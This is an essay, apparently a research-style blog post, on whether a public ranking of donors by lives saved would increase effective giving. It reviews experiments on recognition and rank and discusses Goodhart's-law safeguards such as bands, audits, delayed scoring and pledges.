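The model also covers shame, which Olds is counting on. If a group contains only a few very selfish people, the others will give to avoid being mistaken for them, and the pressure grows as more people give. Such a group can end up with almost everyone giving or almost nobody giving. If the group instead contains a few saintly people whom the rest would like to resemble, each new giver makes giving less of an honour. Nobody knows which description fits billionaires. In the first case, a popular list could persuade some to give and so increase the pressure on the rest, while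 in the second, its early successes would make later ones harder.

### Experiments on recognition

In an experiment called Click for Charity, 161 Princeton undergraduates raised money by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. About half worked in private. The rest knew that they would have to tell the others in the room how much they had raised. Students working for the American Red Cross pressed an average of 517 pairs of keys in private and 900 in public. Some students also received a payment equal to the donation they raised. This increased the private average to 737 pairs but did not increase the public average, which was 814. Payment was less effective in public, as the model predicts.

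The extra effort raised little extra money for the Red Cross. The first 200 pairs earned the charity a cent each, the next 200 half a cent each, and later pairs progressively less. A student who pressed 900 pairs therefore raised less than a dollar more than one who pressed 517.

Karlan and McConnell (2013), in *Hey Look at Me*, tested whether public recognition increases giving. Student volunteers phoned 4,168 people who had previously given to Dwight Hall, a service organisation at Yale, and asked each for $100. For three-quarters of them, chosen at random, the callers added that a newsletter would print the names of donors who gave at least $100, or at least $500. This raised the share who gave anything by 2.7 percentage points, from roughly 11% to 14%, and the share who gave at least $100 by 1.8 points. The callers knew which script they were reading and may have tried harder with one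 than the other. The extra money could also have come out of gifts to other charities.

Relatively few donors gave just enough to qualify for a higher category in the newsletter, so they didn't seem to be seeking the most recognition for the least money. That is mildly reassuring about gaming, but such calculation is much easier on the Impact List, where visitors can see exactly where a gift would place them.

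People who give in public may want to set an example rather than gain status. To separate these motives, Karlan and McConnell had 94 students divide $5 between themselves and a health charity three times. They wrote each student's name and second gift on a board, either before the third decision, so that it could influence the others, or after it. After adjusting for differences in first gifts, they found that students who could influence others gave $0.13 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. J-PAL's summary, *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States*, concludes that recognition works because donors want status and not because they want to set an example. That conclusion is too confident, because an experiment with 94 students could have missed a modest desire to set an example.

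The most encouraging result for supporters of rankings comes from a study of hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, *No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014). A Zambian health organisation trained 771 of them to sell female condoms and talk to customers about HIV. Some were unpaid volunteers, some kept 10% of the price of each pack, and some kept 90%. The rest earned a star for each pack they sold. A visiting representative stamped the stars on a large paper thermometer in the shop, labelled as a measure of the stylist's contribution to the community's health. Stylists in this group who sold more than 216 packs in a year would also get a certificate at a ceremony.

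Stylists with stars sold more than twice as many packs as any other group. The researchers estimate that the whole programme would have sold 23,102 condoms if everyone had earned stars, 12,562 if everyone had kept 90% of the price, and 10,732 with volunteers alone. The effect lasted all year. To check that the thermometers weren't just good advertising, the researchers put similar ones in some other shops, with stars for the average sales in the area, and found no effect. The stars also seemed to work better where more neighbouring shops had them, which suggests that stylists cared what their peers thought.

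A stylist could have earned stars without selling the packs, by ordering them at about 10 US cents each and hiding them. To guard against mistakes in the sales figures, representatives also counted each shop's stock every month, and the two measures agreed closely. Few compilers of donor rankings could make such checks. The stars also rewarded each stylist for her own sales, regardless of what other shops sold, so the experiment is better evidence for displaying a score than for ranking people.

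Recognition can also reduce giving. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021), a review of research on the social costs of generosity, cites several examples, including one by Savary and Goldsmith (2020). One explanation is that donors judge their own motives. A woman who gives quietly can tell herself that she did it out of kindness, but if the charity promises to print her name, she may no longer be sure. The review also describes a 2018 meta-analysis by Bradley and colleagues of whether people behave better when others can see them. On average they did, but only slightly, and the effect varied greatly between settings.

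Some donors would prefer not to appear on a list. Bénabou and Tirole cite research suggesting that fewer than 1% of donations are usually anonymous, but *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations* reports that 21% of the donations in its data from the fundraising website GoFundMe were anonymous. Raihani and Power add that people are more likely to hide a gift when it is especially generous. A list could therefore have the most trouble attracting the most generous donors.

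### Experiments on rank

Ted Turner claimed that Bill Gates and Warren Buffett had told him they would be inclined to give more if someone published a list of givers. Duffy and Kornienko (2010) open *Does competition affect giving?* with this claim, and they tested the idea in a laboratory. Their subjects were 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every student decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in another room. The experimenter then ranked the group on a blackboard, using code letters to hide their identities.

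Some groups were ranked by how much they gave and others by how much they kept. In the control groups the order was random, and the students knew it. Nobody earned anything by coming first. These were the average gifts:

| Basis of the ranking | First round | Later rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given | $3.00 | $2.54 | $2.59 |
| Chance | $1.25 | $1.38 | $1.37 |
| Amount kept | $1.77 | $0.62 | $0.74 |

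Students in the generosity contest gave nearly twice as much as those in the control groups. But there were only four groups of each kind, and the difference was barely statistically significant even by a lenient standard. Most of the difference appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen a ranking. The prospect of competing may have made these students more generous, or they may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Duffy and Kornienko doubt the second explanation, because students who expected to be ranked by how much money they kept didn't start out as the least generous.

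Giving in the generosity contest also declined in the later rounds. Competing to give the most costs people money, while competing to keep the most leaves them with more. Some students may also have used their changing ranks to work out how little they could give without looking stingy.

The ranking by money kept had a clearer effect, reducing gifts to about half of what the control groups gave. So the experiment supports Turner's complaint about the Forbes 400 better than it supports his remedy. It largely separated rank from fame, since participants were identified on the blackboard only by letters. Duffy and Kornienko expect the effect to be stronger among rich donors whose names are public. Consistent with this, contests of generosity in another laboratory experiment sustained cooperation when the prizes were unique trophies that winners could display, but not when they were ordinary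 rewards of equal value.

Raihani and Smith (2015) studied giving outside the laboratory in *Competitive helping in online giving*, using the fundraising pages of runners in the 2014 London Marathon, where visitors could see what earlier donors had given. The University of Bristol's *Men donate competitively on women's fundraising webpages* reports that 668 of 2,561 pages met the study's criteria. After a large donation, later donors gave about £10 more on average. When a man had made the large donation to an attractive woman, other men gave a further £28. *Competitive helping in online giving* estimates this response at about four times that of men in other situations. Women didn't compete in this way for attractive men.

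Visible gifts can also lower what other people give. If everyone has been giving about £30, the first gift of £10 brings later ones closer to £20, according to the researchers' own article in The Conversation, *Attractive fundraisers and alpha male donors spur bidding wars*. A list on which most billionaires have given away 1% of their fortunes might likewise lead the next one to think 1% is normal.

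Raihani and Smith didn't assign the large donations at random, so something else about those pages might explain part of the increase. Still, it is hard to see what else would have made men give so much more in that one situation. The men's rivalry probably raised money for charity, but it depended on who was asking, which is unrelated to how much good the money would do.

### Whether recognition improves the choice of charity

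Click for Charity hints at how an audience affects people's choices. Some students raised money for the National Rifle Association (NRA), which most Princeton undergraduates disliked. Students pressed about 180 more pairs of keys for the Red Cross than for the NRA in private, and about 500 more in public. They didn't choose their charity, but they put more effort into a popular one when others would find out. If audiences admired effective charities, publicity would do what Olds wants.

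People generally don't seem to admire donors for being effective. In the research Raihani and Power review, people think less of donors who choose a charity for its cost-effectiveness than of donors who choose out of empathy. They rate a gift of time above a gift of money, even while admitting that the money often does more good. They pay more attention to how much a donor sacrificed than to how much anyone benefited, and their praise hardly grows with the effectiveness of the help. Someone who deliberates before helping looks calculating, and the Impact List encourages donors to calculate.

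Supporters of rankings can treat this as a reason to publish them. If people applaud donors without considering effectiveness, donors who want applause have little reason to care about it, and a respected list might change that. But the list works only if readers admire the people at the top, and publishing a figure can't make them do so. None of the experiments described here rewarded donors for choosing a more effective charity. An obvious test would be to rank some donors by dollars given and others by lives saved, then compare which charities they chose. Until someone does this, the claim that an impact ranking redirects money rests mostly on the hope that donors will compete over lives saved as they already compete over other things.

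### Hostility and shame

People sometimes disparage those who behave better than they do, a tendency psychologists call do-gooder derogation. Raihani and Power describe an experiment by Parks and Stone in which groups paid into a common fund and could vote to expel a member. Players expelled the most generous member as often as the most selfish one, and one player explained that the generous member "makes us all look bad."

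In similar games, outsiders who had no contribution of their own to compare rarely punished the generous. This suggests that a list of donors is more likely to be attacked by other donors, whose behaviour Olds most wants to change, than by the general public. A billionaire ranked 60th can give more, but it is cheaper to tell journalists that the list is nonsense or that the leader is a show-off. The public may still object, because people sometimes judge someone who profits from doing good more harshly than someone who does no good at all. Raihani and Power suggest that being open about such benefits can help. Companies that admit their good works are also good for business tend to get better ratings than those that claim purely moral reasons.

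Even when recognition works, some people suffer from it. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022), Luigi Butera, Robert Metcalfe and colleagues ran experiments on exercise and charitable work, and put a money value on how people felt about having their performance made public. Publicity increased effort, but it also made high performers considerably better off and low performers considerably worse off. A count of the extra money raised would leave out these gains and losses.

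The embarrassment a ranking causes seems a small harm when it falls on billionaires. If embarrassing one rich man leads to a gift that saves 1,000 children, few people would object. The embarrassment would be harder to defend if ordinary donors began to compare totals. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary could feel ashamed of saving one person a year, even though she could do very little more.

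### Whether the effects last

The stars in Lusaka worked for a year, but stylists could earn them throughout that year. The Yale results come from one round of phone calls, and the students in Pittsburgh became less generous within an hour. None of these studies followed people after the recognition ended, when those who gave only for their image would have lost their reason to give. A permanent list would preserve that reason for as long as people kept reading it.

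Changes in motive are even harder to observe. Before the hairdressers in Lusaka started selling, Ashraf and colleagues gave each of them 12,500 kwacha, about $2.50, and invited them to donate some of it to a hospice for people with HIV. Those who gave more responded more strongly to both the stars and the cash payments. This counts against the fear that rewards put off the people who care most. It doesn't show that their motives stayed the same, because the researchers tested generosity only before the year of stars.

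Nearly all this evidence comes from people unlike the ones Olds ranks. Donors to Dwight Hall gave $186 on average, and the students in Pittsburgh were dividing $10. A billionaire might respond more strongly, since he has money to spare and is used to competing, or less strongly, since he is already famous and has buildings named after him. The model gives some support to the second possibility. If image-driven giving grows with the cube root of publicity, a list that doubled a donor's publicity would increase that part of his giving by only 26%. But 26% of what a billionaire gives for his image could be a very large sum, so even a weak effect might be worth having.

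### When a worse motive costs lives

Recognition may both bring in more money, as its supporters say, and make donors vainer, as its critics say. The vanity would matter even if the people the money helps seemed better off overall, because motive also governs the things people do that the score doesn't measure.

A donor ranked tenth might hear that a rival is about to give $50 million to a charity that saves a life for every $50,000. The donor knows of another charity that saves a life for every $5,000 and needs more money. He might be able to persuade the rival to switch with one phone call, and the gift would then save 10,000 people instead of 1,000. He would get no credit in the ranking, though, and the rival might overtake him. He will make the call if he wants people to live, but if he mainly wants to stay in tenth place, he has a reason to keep quiet. His score wouldn't fall even if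 9,000 more people died as a result.

Competition may make such calls less likely. In one laboratory experiment, people whose pay had depended on beating others became more envious of their competitors and more spiteful in some later decisions about giving. A donor whose standing depends on how much good he has done also has a motive to overrate his own cause and underrate other people's, and he may do both sincerely.

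Whether public recognition produces more good depends on how much of the good donors can do is left out of the ranking. Recognition is worth using if nearly all the good they can do comes from large public gifts to charities that researchers understand well, because a vain donor will then do almost as much good as a kind one. But if much of it comes from sharing advice, admitting mistakes and refusing profitable but harmful business, a ranking could increase the gifts it counts and still leave people worse off.

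## What would keep a ranking from becoming the target

Manheim treats Goodhart's law as an engineering problem, which offers some encouragement to people who would publish a ranking only if it were strictly designed. He thinks people too often use whatever figure is easiest to get without asking what it will encourage, so even a modest amount of thought should help, though he doesn't promise a metric that nobody can exploit.

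### Manheim's strategies

A publisher should first decide what the list is for. Olds wants donors to give more and to choose better charities, and a single total of lives saved can serve both aims, but it can't also measure generosity. If the publisher added points for sacrifice to please readers who want to know who is generous, the score would measure neither impact nor generosity. Manheim recommends settling such disagreements through discussion before choosing a metric, and thinks a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than none. The discussion takes time, and people who wanted a different list may lose interest.

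The publisher should also ask whether what the list rewards causes good or merely tends to accompany it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions asked. Students will then ask pointless questions. If effective donors tend to publish long explanations of their grants, a list that gave credit for explanations would mostly lead donors to write longer documents.

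Designers can also imagine how people will game the metric, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. It resembles the pre-mortem, in which people planning a project suppose that it has failed and explain why. For a list of donors, each designer could look for the easiest way to climb ten places without helping anybody. Someone would probably soon think of moving shares into their own foundation. The publisher can write a rule against that, but every rule makes the list harder to understand, and Manheim warns that rules can end up dictating methods. For example, if the list credited only treatments that had passed a randomised trial, donors would not gain a place by paying for the first trial of a new treatment.

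Diversification means using several measures instead of one. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art add nothing to it. A list of donations gives no credit for sharing advice or admitting that a grant failed. Even a crude measure of such things, such as the share of a foundation's grants whose results it publishes, would reduce the pressure to neglect them. Extra measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, and they make a list harder to follow. When New Zealand's National Business Review dropped the word "Rich" from its Rich List, The Spinoff's *Hold on! Did the NBR just kill the Rich List?* observed that ranking starts to break down when it includes more complex and subjective qualities, even though these better capture a person's value.

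Secrecy works well for exams, because students who don't know the questions have to learn the subject, but the formula behind a public list wouldn't stay secret for long. If a donor gave $10 million to a single charity and the list credits him with 2,000 lives, anyone can work out that the formula uses $5,000 per life. Visitors would also learn nothing about charities from a secret formula, and Olds already worries that people won't trust his estimates.

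A publisher could also choose the measure afterwards. In Manheim's more careful version, the publisher announces a fixed set of measures in advance, and at the end of the year an uninvolved third party sets their weights or drops any that people have gamed. Donors who expect this have less reason to exploit any of the measures. But they also have to wait to learn how they did, and the losers will suspect favouritism, perhaps rightly. In the discussion under *Proposal*, one commenter suggested adjusting the weights partly for strategic reasons, for instance favouring a rich donor's cause to attract him. Anyone who learned that a publisher had done this would have no reason to believe the rest of the list.

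A lottery could set the weights instead, which would remove the suspicion of favouritism. Manheim adds that the publisher can announce the lottery's rules beforehand. But the weights would no longer reflect what matters most, and a donor who fell from 12th to 30th because of a random draw could reasonably call the drop unfair.

Secrecy, lotteries and late choices suit employers better than the publisher of a list, because an employee who distrusts the bonus formula may still do her job for her salary, while a donor who distrusts a ranking can ignore it. Manheim also suggests using human judgment, which has a similar problem here. Charity directors know a lot about which donors are helpful, but they would be judging people whose money they need.

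### How much should depend on a place

The damage from a flawed score depends on how much people care about it. The economist George Baker studied this by modeling a worker whose employer rewards a score only partly related to the employer's goal. The same model can describe a donor in a ranking.

The donor chooses how much effort to put into each of several actions. Call his list of efforts a. It costs him ½|a|², where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the one before. The good he does is f·a, and his score is g·a. The dot means that we multiply each effort by its weight and add the results, so f contains the weights for doing good and g the weights for scoring points. If the ranking gives him b units of esteem per point, he will choose his efforts to maximise

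b × (g·a) − ½|a|²

He increases each effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns him, which gives a = b × g. His efforts therefore follow the weights in the score, and f has no influence on them. Subtracting the cost of his effort from the good he does gives

net benefit = b × (f·g) − ½ × b² × |g|²

which is highest when

b = f·g ÷ |g|²

The reward Baker considers is a wage, which cancels out of the net benefit because the worker gains exactly what the employer pays. Esteem from a ranking is similar in one respect, since a donor can move up only if someone else moves down.

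Suppose there are two actions, useful giving and publicity. Only useful giving does good, so f = (1, 0). But a unit of publicity adds twice as much to the score as a unit of useful giving, so g = (1, 2). Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 1 + 4 = 5, so the best strength is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

| Strength of the reward | Useful giving | Publicity | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
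| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Above a strength of 0.4, the ranking does more harm than good. If the score counted only useful giving, the best strength would be 1 and the net benefit would be 0.5. The flawed score can produce at most a fifth of that benefit.

We can also use Baker's formula to measure the benefit of diversification. Suppose the publisher adds a second measure that donors can inflate by a different trick, such as reclassifying old grants. With three actions (useful giving, publicity and reclassifying), the two measures have the weights (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and their average is (1, 1, 1). The best strength rises from 0.2 to 0.33 and the net benefit from 0.1 to 0.17. If publicity inflated both measures equally, adding the second would change nothing, which is the problem Manheim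 warns about. Tossing a coin at the end of the year to decide which measure counts would have the same effect as averaging them, at least on a donor who cares only about his expected score. In this case, a lottery would reduce trust somewhat without improving on the average.

In the table, though, a stronger ranking always does more for the people who need help, and the harm is the effort the donor wastes. A supporter might reply that wasting a billionaire's time is acceptable if more children get vaccinated. That is a good reply as long as the publicity doesn't use up anything that would otherwise have done good.

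*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a measure does become the target. In its main model, the burden on a person depends on the total attention he gives to all his tasks, so when a reward draws more attention to one task, the others get less. The leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and writing, and concentrate on the basic skills in the test. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test.

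Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure some of the work well and people respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for someone's attention, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. The fixed wage works only if people will do some of the work without a bonus, which is true of many donors. Older theories explained weak incentives mainly by workers' dislike of risk. This argument doesn't, so it can apply to billionaires, who can afford to lose money.

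Suppose a foundation has ten employees. Six find new grants, and each saves 100 lives a year, which the list counts toward the founder's score. The other four study past grants and tell other funders what failed. Each of them saves 150 lives a year, but the list doesn't count these. Together, the ten employees save 1,200 people a year. If the founder moves three of the four to finding grants, his score rises from 600 to 900, but the foundation saves only 1,050 people.

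Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest alternatives to weaker rewards. One is to restrict the tempting activity. A publisher would do this by refusing credit for money that a donor moves into his own foundation. Another is to assign the easily measured tasks to some people and the rest to others, and to offer strong rewards only to the first group. For a list, that would mean ranking gifts to well-studied health programmes and leaving out gifts for research or for preventing catastrophes.

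Olds has been considering almost the opposite, a separate site about AI existential risk alone (*Introducing Impact List*, LessWrong). It would avoid the hardest comparisons between causes and might include research, companies, and policy as well as donations. Covering one cause is sensible, but AI risk is among the hardest causes to measure. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, the rewards for a high place on that site should be kept especially weak.

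The publisher of a list can't set the reward for ranking high the way an employer sets a bonus, because the reward depends on how much readers care about the list. In 2022 Olds thought it might be worth spending enormous resources to make nearly everyone vaguely aware of his rankings. If he succeeded, the reward could grow far beyond what the score's accuracy justified. He would have no simple way to reduce it, and would have to design the list so that readers had less to care about.

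### Changes to the scores and places

Shrinking the estimates toward the average addresses regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes calculating the expected value of the goal for each value of the proxy, if the relationship between them is known. For example, if errors are as large as the real differences between donors, a donor estimated at 1,000 times the median should get a score of about 119. Shrinking makes the figures more accurate, but it can change the order only when the estimates for some causes are noisier than those for others.

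The publisher has to decide how noisy the estimates for each cause are and what average to shrink them towards, which gives critics two more choices to dispute. In 2022 Olds considered a rougher version of the idea, rating causes more cautiously than he believed was right, especially those concerned with the distant future. He guessed that it would be better to start with his best estimates and explain them well. Shrinking also does little to prevent gaming. In the example with equal errors, a donor who uses a trick to double his measured score still raises his shrunken score by 41%.

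Rank intervals also deal with regressional Goodhart and remove some of the reward for adversarial tricks. With errors that large, a donor in the middle of a list of 73 would have a 90% interval from about 10th place to about 64th. If the typical error were only a factor of three, the interval would still run from about 18th to about 56th. A donor who moved from 37th to 35th on such a list would have little to boast about. These intervals would show the uncertainty accurately, but many visitors would find them dull, and donors who enjoy competing would have little to compete for.

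A simpler option is to group people into bands. A publisher could put those with 1,000 to 10,000 lives saved in one band and those with 10,000 to 100,000 in the next, and list the names in each band alphabetically. Most small tricks would then achieve nothing. But a donor who has saved 9,800 lives has a strong reason to find another 200 by any means, and once he has them he has little reason to do more for years. Manheim describes something similar in aviation. Once regulators had limited airline crews' working hours and airlines had to record them, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Some crews may therefore work more than they did before anyone measured their hours.

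Delayed scoring would help against adversarial and extremal Goodhart. In the simplest form, the publisher gives a donor credit only when money leaves his foundation and reaches a working charity. A stricter publisher could wait until somebody had measured the results. Suppose a $10 billion gift was expected to save a life for every $5,000, but the charity ran out of people it could help cheaply and ended up spending $20,000 per life. The donor would get credit for 500,000 lives instead of two million.

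Waiting to score gifts by their results, however, would teach donors to avoid good gambles. One commenter on the 2022 proposal asked what credit somebody should get for giving $1 billion to a promising Alzheimer's treatment that fails. A list that scored only results would give none. Gifts to prevent a catastrophe might never produce an observable result. A reasonable compromise would be to wait until the money has reached the charity and then credit the gift's expected value, using accounts that somebody has checked. This would still delay the reward, and an eighty-year-old donor may not want to wait.

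Outside audits also address adversarial Goodhart, and they can restrain the publisher as well as the donors. Olds thinks the biggest obstacle to making the site popular is people's lack of trust in his process. *Introducing Impact List* suggests letting users attach notes to individual assumptions and publishing the language model exchanges behind the estimates. Olds also imagines a council of several models, which would give no person or group special influence over the result. These measures would make honest mistakes easier to find, but they would also show donors and charities which assumptions to attack.

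An auditor can choose at random which donors to check each year, which avoids the unfairness of choosing the ranking's weights at random. The auditor also needs funding from someone who isn't on the list. In 2022 a commenter suggested that smaller donors pay for the project so that it wouldn't depend on Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded.

An independent check that never affects the ranking could reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. Garrabrant recommends choosing by one proxy and then judging the choices by a second, whose errors are unrelated to the first's. He offers this as a remedy for regressional Goodhart, but it can also expose causal and adversarial failures. For instance, a separate team could visit ten randomly chosen charities every year and publish only the overall result. If the team confirms 70% of the claimed benefits in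 the first year and 50% in the third, while donors' scores keep rising, something is wrong with the scores.

The team would have to resist pressure to use its findings for anything else. British researchers developed a short phonics test to identify young children who might struggle to read, but according to Manheim, it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools. Similarly, if readers learned which charities had failed the visits, they would want the list to reflect those failures, and charities would start preparing for the visits.

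### One list or several

Showing rankings under several worldviews side by side mainly guards against extremal Goodhart, because one extreme assumption can't decide every ranking. In the discussion of his proposal, Olds considered offering just three settings: one that counts only humans, one that also counts animals, and one that gives great weight to the distant future. The same donor might rank 4th, 31st, and 60th under these settings, and would publicize the 4th place.

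A commenter suggested a way to combine such rankings without letting the worldviews with the largest numbers dominate. The publisher could put the worldviews on a common scale, for example by giving 100 points to a $1 million gift to the best charity by each worldview's standards. A gift half as good by the same standards would get 50. The points would no longer depend on whether a worldview counts billions of people or quadrillions. But the publisher would be choosing to treat $1 million for the best animal charity as always equal to $1 million for the best health charity, and no research supports that equality.

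The main difficulty with using these designs to prevent gaming is that they all make a list harder to explain, harder to agree on or less exciting to climb. A list can influence donors if it is simple enough to repeat in conversation, everybody uses the same one, and a high place brings admiration, but these features also make it worth gaming.

Forbes has the first two advantages already. Lane explained True Net Worth to a TED audience in one sentence. Good Good Good reported that Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, rises from 806th place to 131st on that measure. Visitors don't adjust any assumptions, and many people already know the publisher. But because the measure is so simple, it counts a dollar for a concert hall as much as a dollar for vaccines.

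Olds hoped in 2022 that good default settings would preserve one famous list even if visitors could apply their own values. A commenter proposed setting the defaults by polling the public on how much different outcomes matter and averaging the answers. People who disagreed could adjust sliders, such as one for the value of a chicken's life compared with a human's. A poll would give the defaults some authority that Olds can't give them himself, because he has no reputation as a researcher.

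The poll would need care. If 99 people think a chicken's life is worth a thousandth of a human life and one thinks they are equal, the average is about eleven times the figure almost everybody gave, while the median is still a thousandth. Some of the most important assumptions are also about facts. Olds says he would like the defaults to reflect common opinion on questions of value, but on the risk from AI he prefers the best available estimates, even if most people find them strange. Another commenter had already warned that outsiders might see the list as a black box, or as just someone's opinion, and that it would be hard to offer choices without "dissolving the impact" of the list.

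The same disagreement returned after the launch in 2026. One commenter argued that people would adopt the list widely only if they saw it as the accepted version. Another thought it could attract attention from time to time without becoming a permanent reference. A third wanted to use the site as a source of stories for journalists, such as how little an ordinary person would have to give to save more lives than a billionaire.

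They may have wanted the list for different purposes. An occasional news story is enough to teach readers that charities differ enormously, and hardly anyone would bother to game a website that people visit twice a year. A list will make billionaires compete only if their friends and rivals also read it, and then it needs bands, audits, and the other protections that make it less fun to read. A publisher could keep a single default for comparisons that rest on good evidence, such as those between health charities, and let readers adjust the rest with sliders. That list would be duller than Olds hoped, and many of its most surprising results would be missing from the front page.

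### When people read the rank as a verdict

Shrinking, delays, audits and hidden checks make a list more accurate, but they wouldn't have stopped the nurse from concluding that a billionaire is a better person than she is. Bands and intervals would help her slightly, because they make it harder to say who comes first, but she could still conclude that the people in the top band are the best. Showing rankings under several worldviews side by side would help more, because if she sees that the same man is 4th or 60th depending on what one counts, she may start to wonder what else the list could have counted.

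The ranking's wording matters too. A commenter on the launch complained that most readers would take "lives saved" to mean people who are alive today because of a gift. Olds agreed and considered calling the column "life equivalents". The commenter also suggested separating human lives from animal lives, and certain benefits from possible ones. These changes would make the list less misleading about impact, and "4,000 life equivalents" sounds less heroic than "4,000 lives saved".

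Sorting donors by the share of their wealth they have given doesn't address any of the four variants of Goodhart's law, because it replaces the goal of impact with sacrifice. It also invites readers to judge people. In *Proposal*, Olds himself described Forbes's philanthropy score, which uses this share, as a measure of the giver's virtue. The share may be a fairer way to judge people than a count of lives, but it is easy to distort. *All is not quite as it seems on Forbes’s annual rich list* (Blackhurst, 2026) notes that compilers of rich lists admit their information is incomplete. A man who has given away $1 billion and still has $10 billion has given about 9% of his fortune, but if he hides half of what is left, it will look like 17%.

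Publishers can rate charities instead of people, as GiveWell does. A reader who learns that one charity saves lives more cheaply than another learns nothing about anyone's character. Charities still have reasons to game the ratings, so GiveWell needs protection against adversarial Goodhart as much as Olds does. In GiveWell's *Comment on Barron’s “25 Best Givers” list*, a blog post more than sixteen years old, the writer liked the idea of praising people for their impact instead of the dollars they gave, but doubted that Barron's had done the research. The writer couldn't imagine what information had put a founder of the Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, in eighth place.

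Manheim's suggestion of measuring people without rewarding them could also work for donors. A company can use performance figures to find out who is doing well and ask those employees to mentor the others, instead of awarding bonuses. A researcher could send each donor a private report on what his gifts had probably achieved and what the same money could have done elsewhere. The donor would have nobody to impress, and others would have no public rank to read as a verdict on him. Some donors would ignore the report, but others would learn a lot from it.

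A pledge sets a standard without ranking the people who meet it. Members of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages effective giving, promise to give at least 10% of their income to the charities they believe will use it best. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary meets this standard as fully as a billionaire who joins. Nobody gains standing by giving 11%, so the pledge creates little of the pressure that causes extremal and adversarial Goodhart. Keeping the pledge also depends much less on luck than a person's total of lives saved does, since almost anyone with a decent income can keep it. A pledge still divides people into those who have made it and those who haven't, and some will think less of the second group, but they will be judging people on a promise that each person can choose whether to make.

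People have no reason to exceed a fixed standard once they have met it. Manheim gives the example of emissions targets, where countries that had met their targets had no further reason to cut emissions. Ten per cent of income is also a lot for a nurse to give, but a man with $10 billion in shares and a salary of $1 million could meet the same pledge with $100,000. A higher standard for the rich, based on wealth, would help, though somebody would again have to find out how rich they are. Once the man had met that standard, he would still have no rival to overtake, so a pledge would not create the continuous auction that Olds hoped would bring in billions.

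Liu Zongzhou recommended keeping a private record that listed faults but not good deeds. A public version would give donors no total to be proud of, but it probably wouldn't motivate a billionaire to give away another $50 million.
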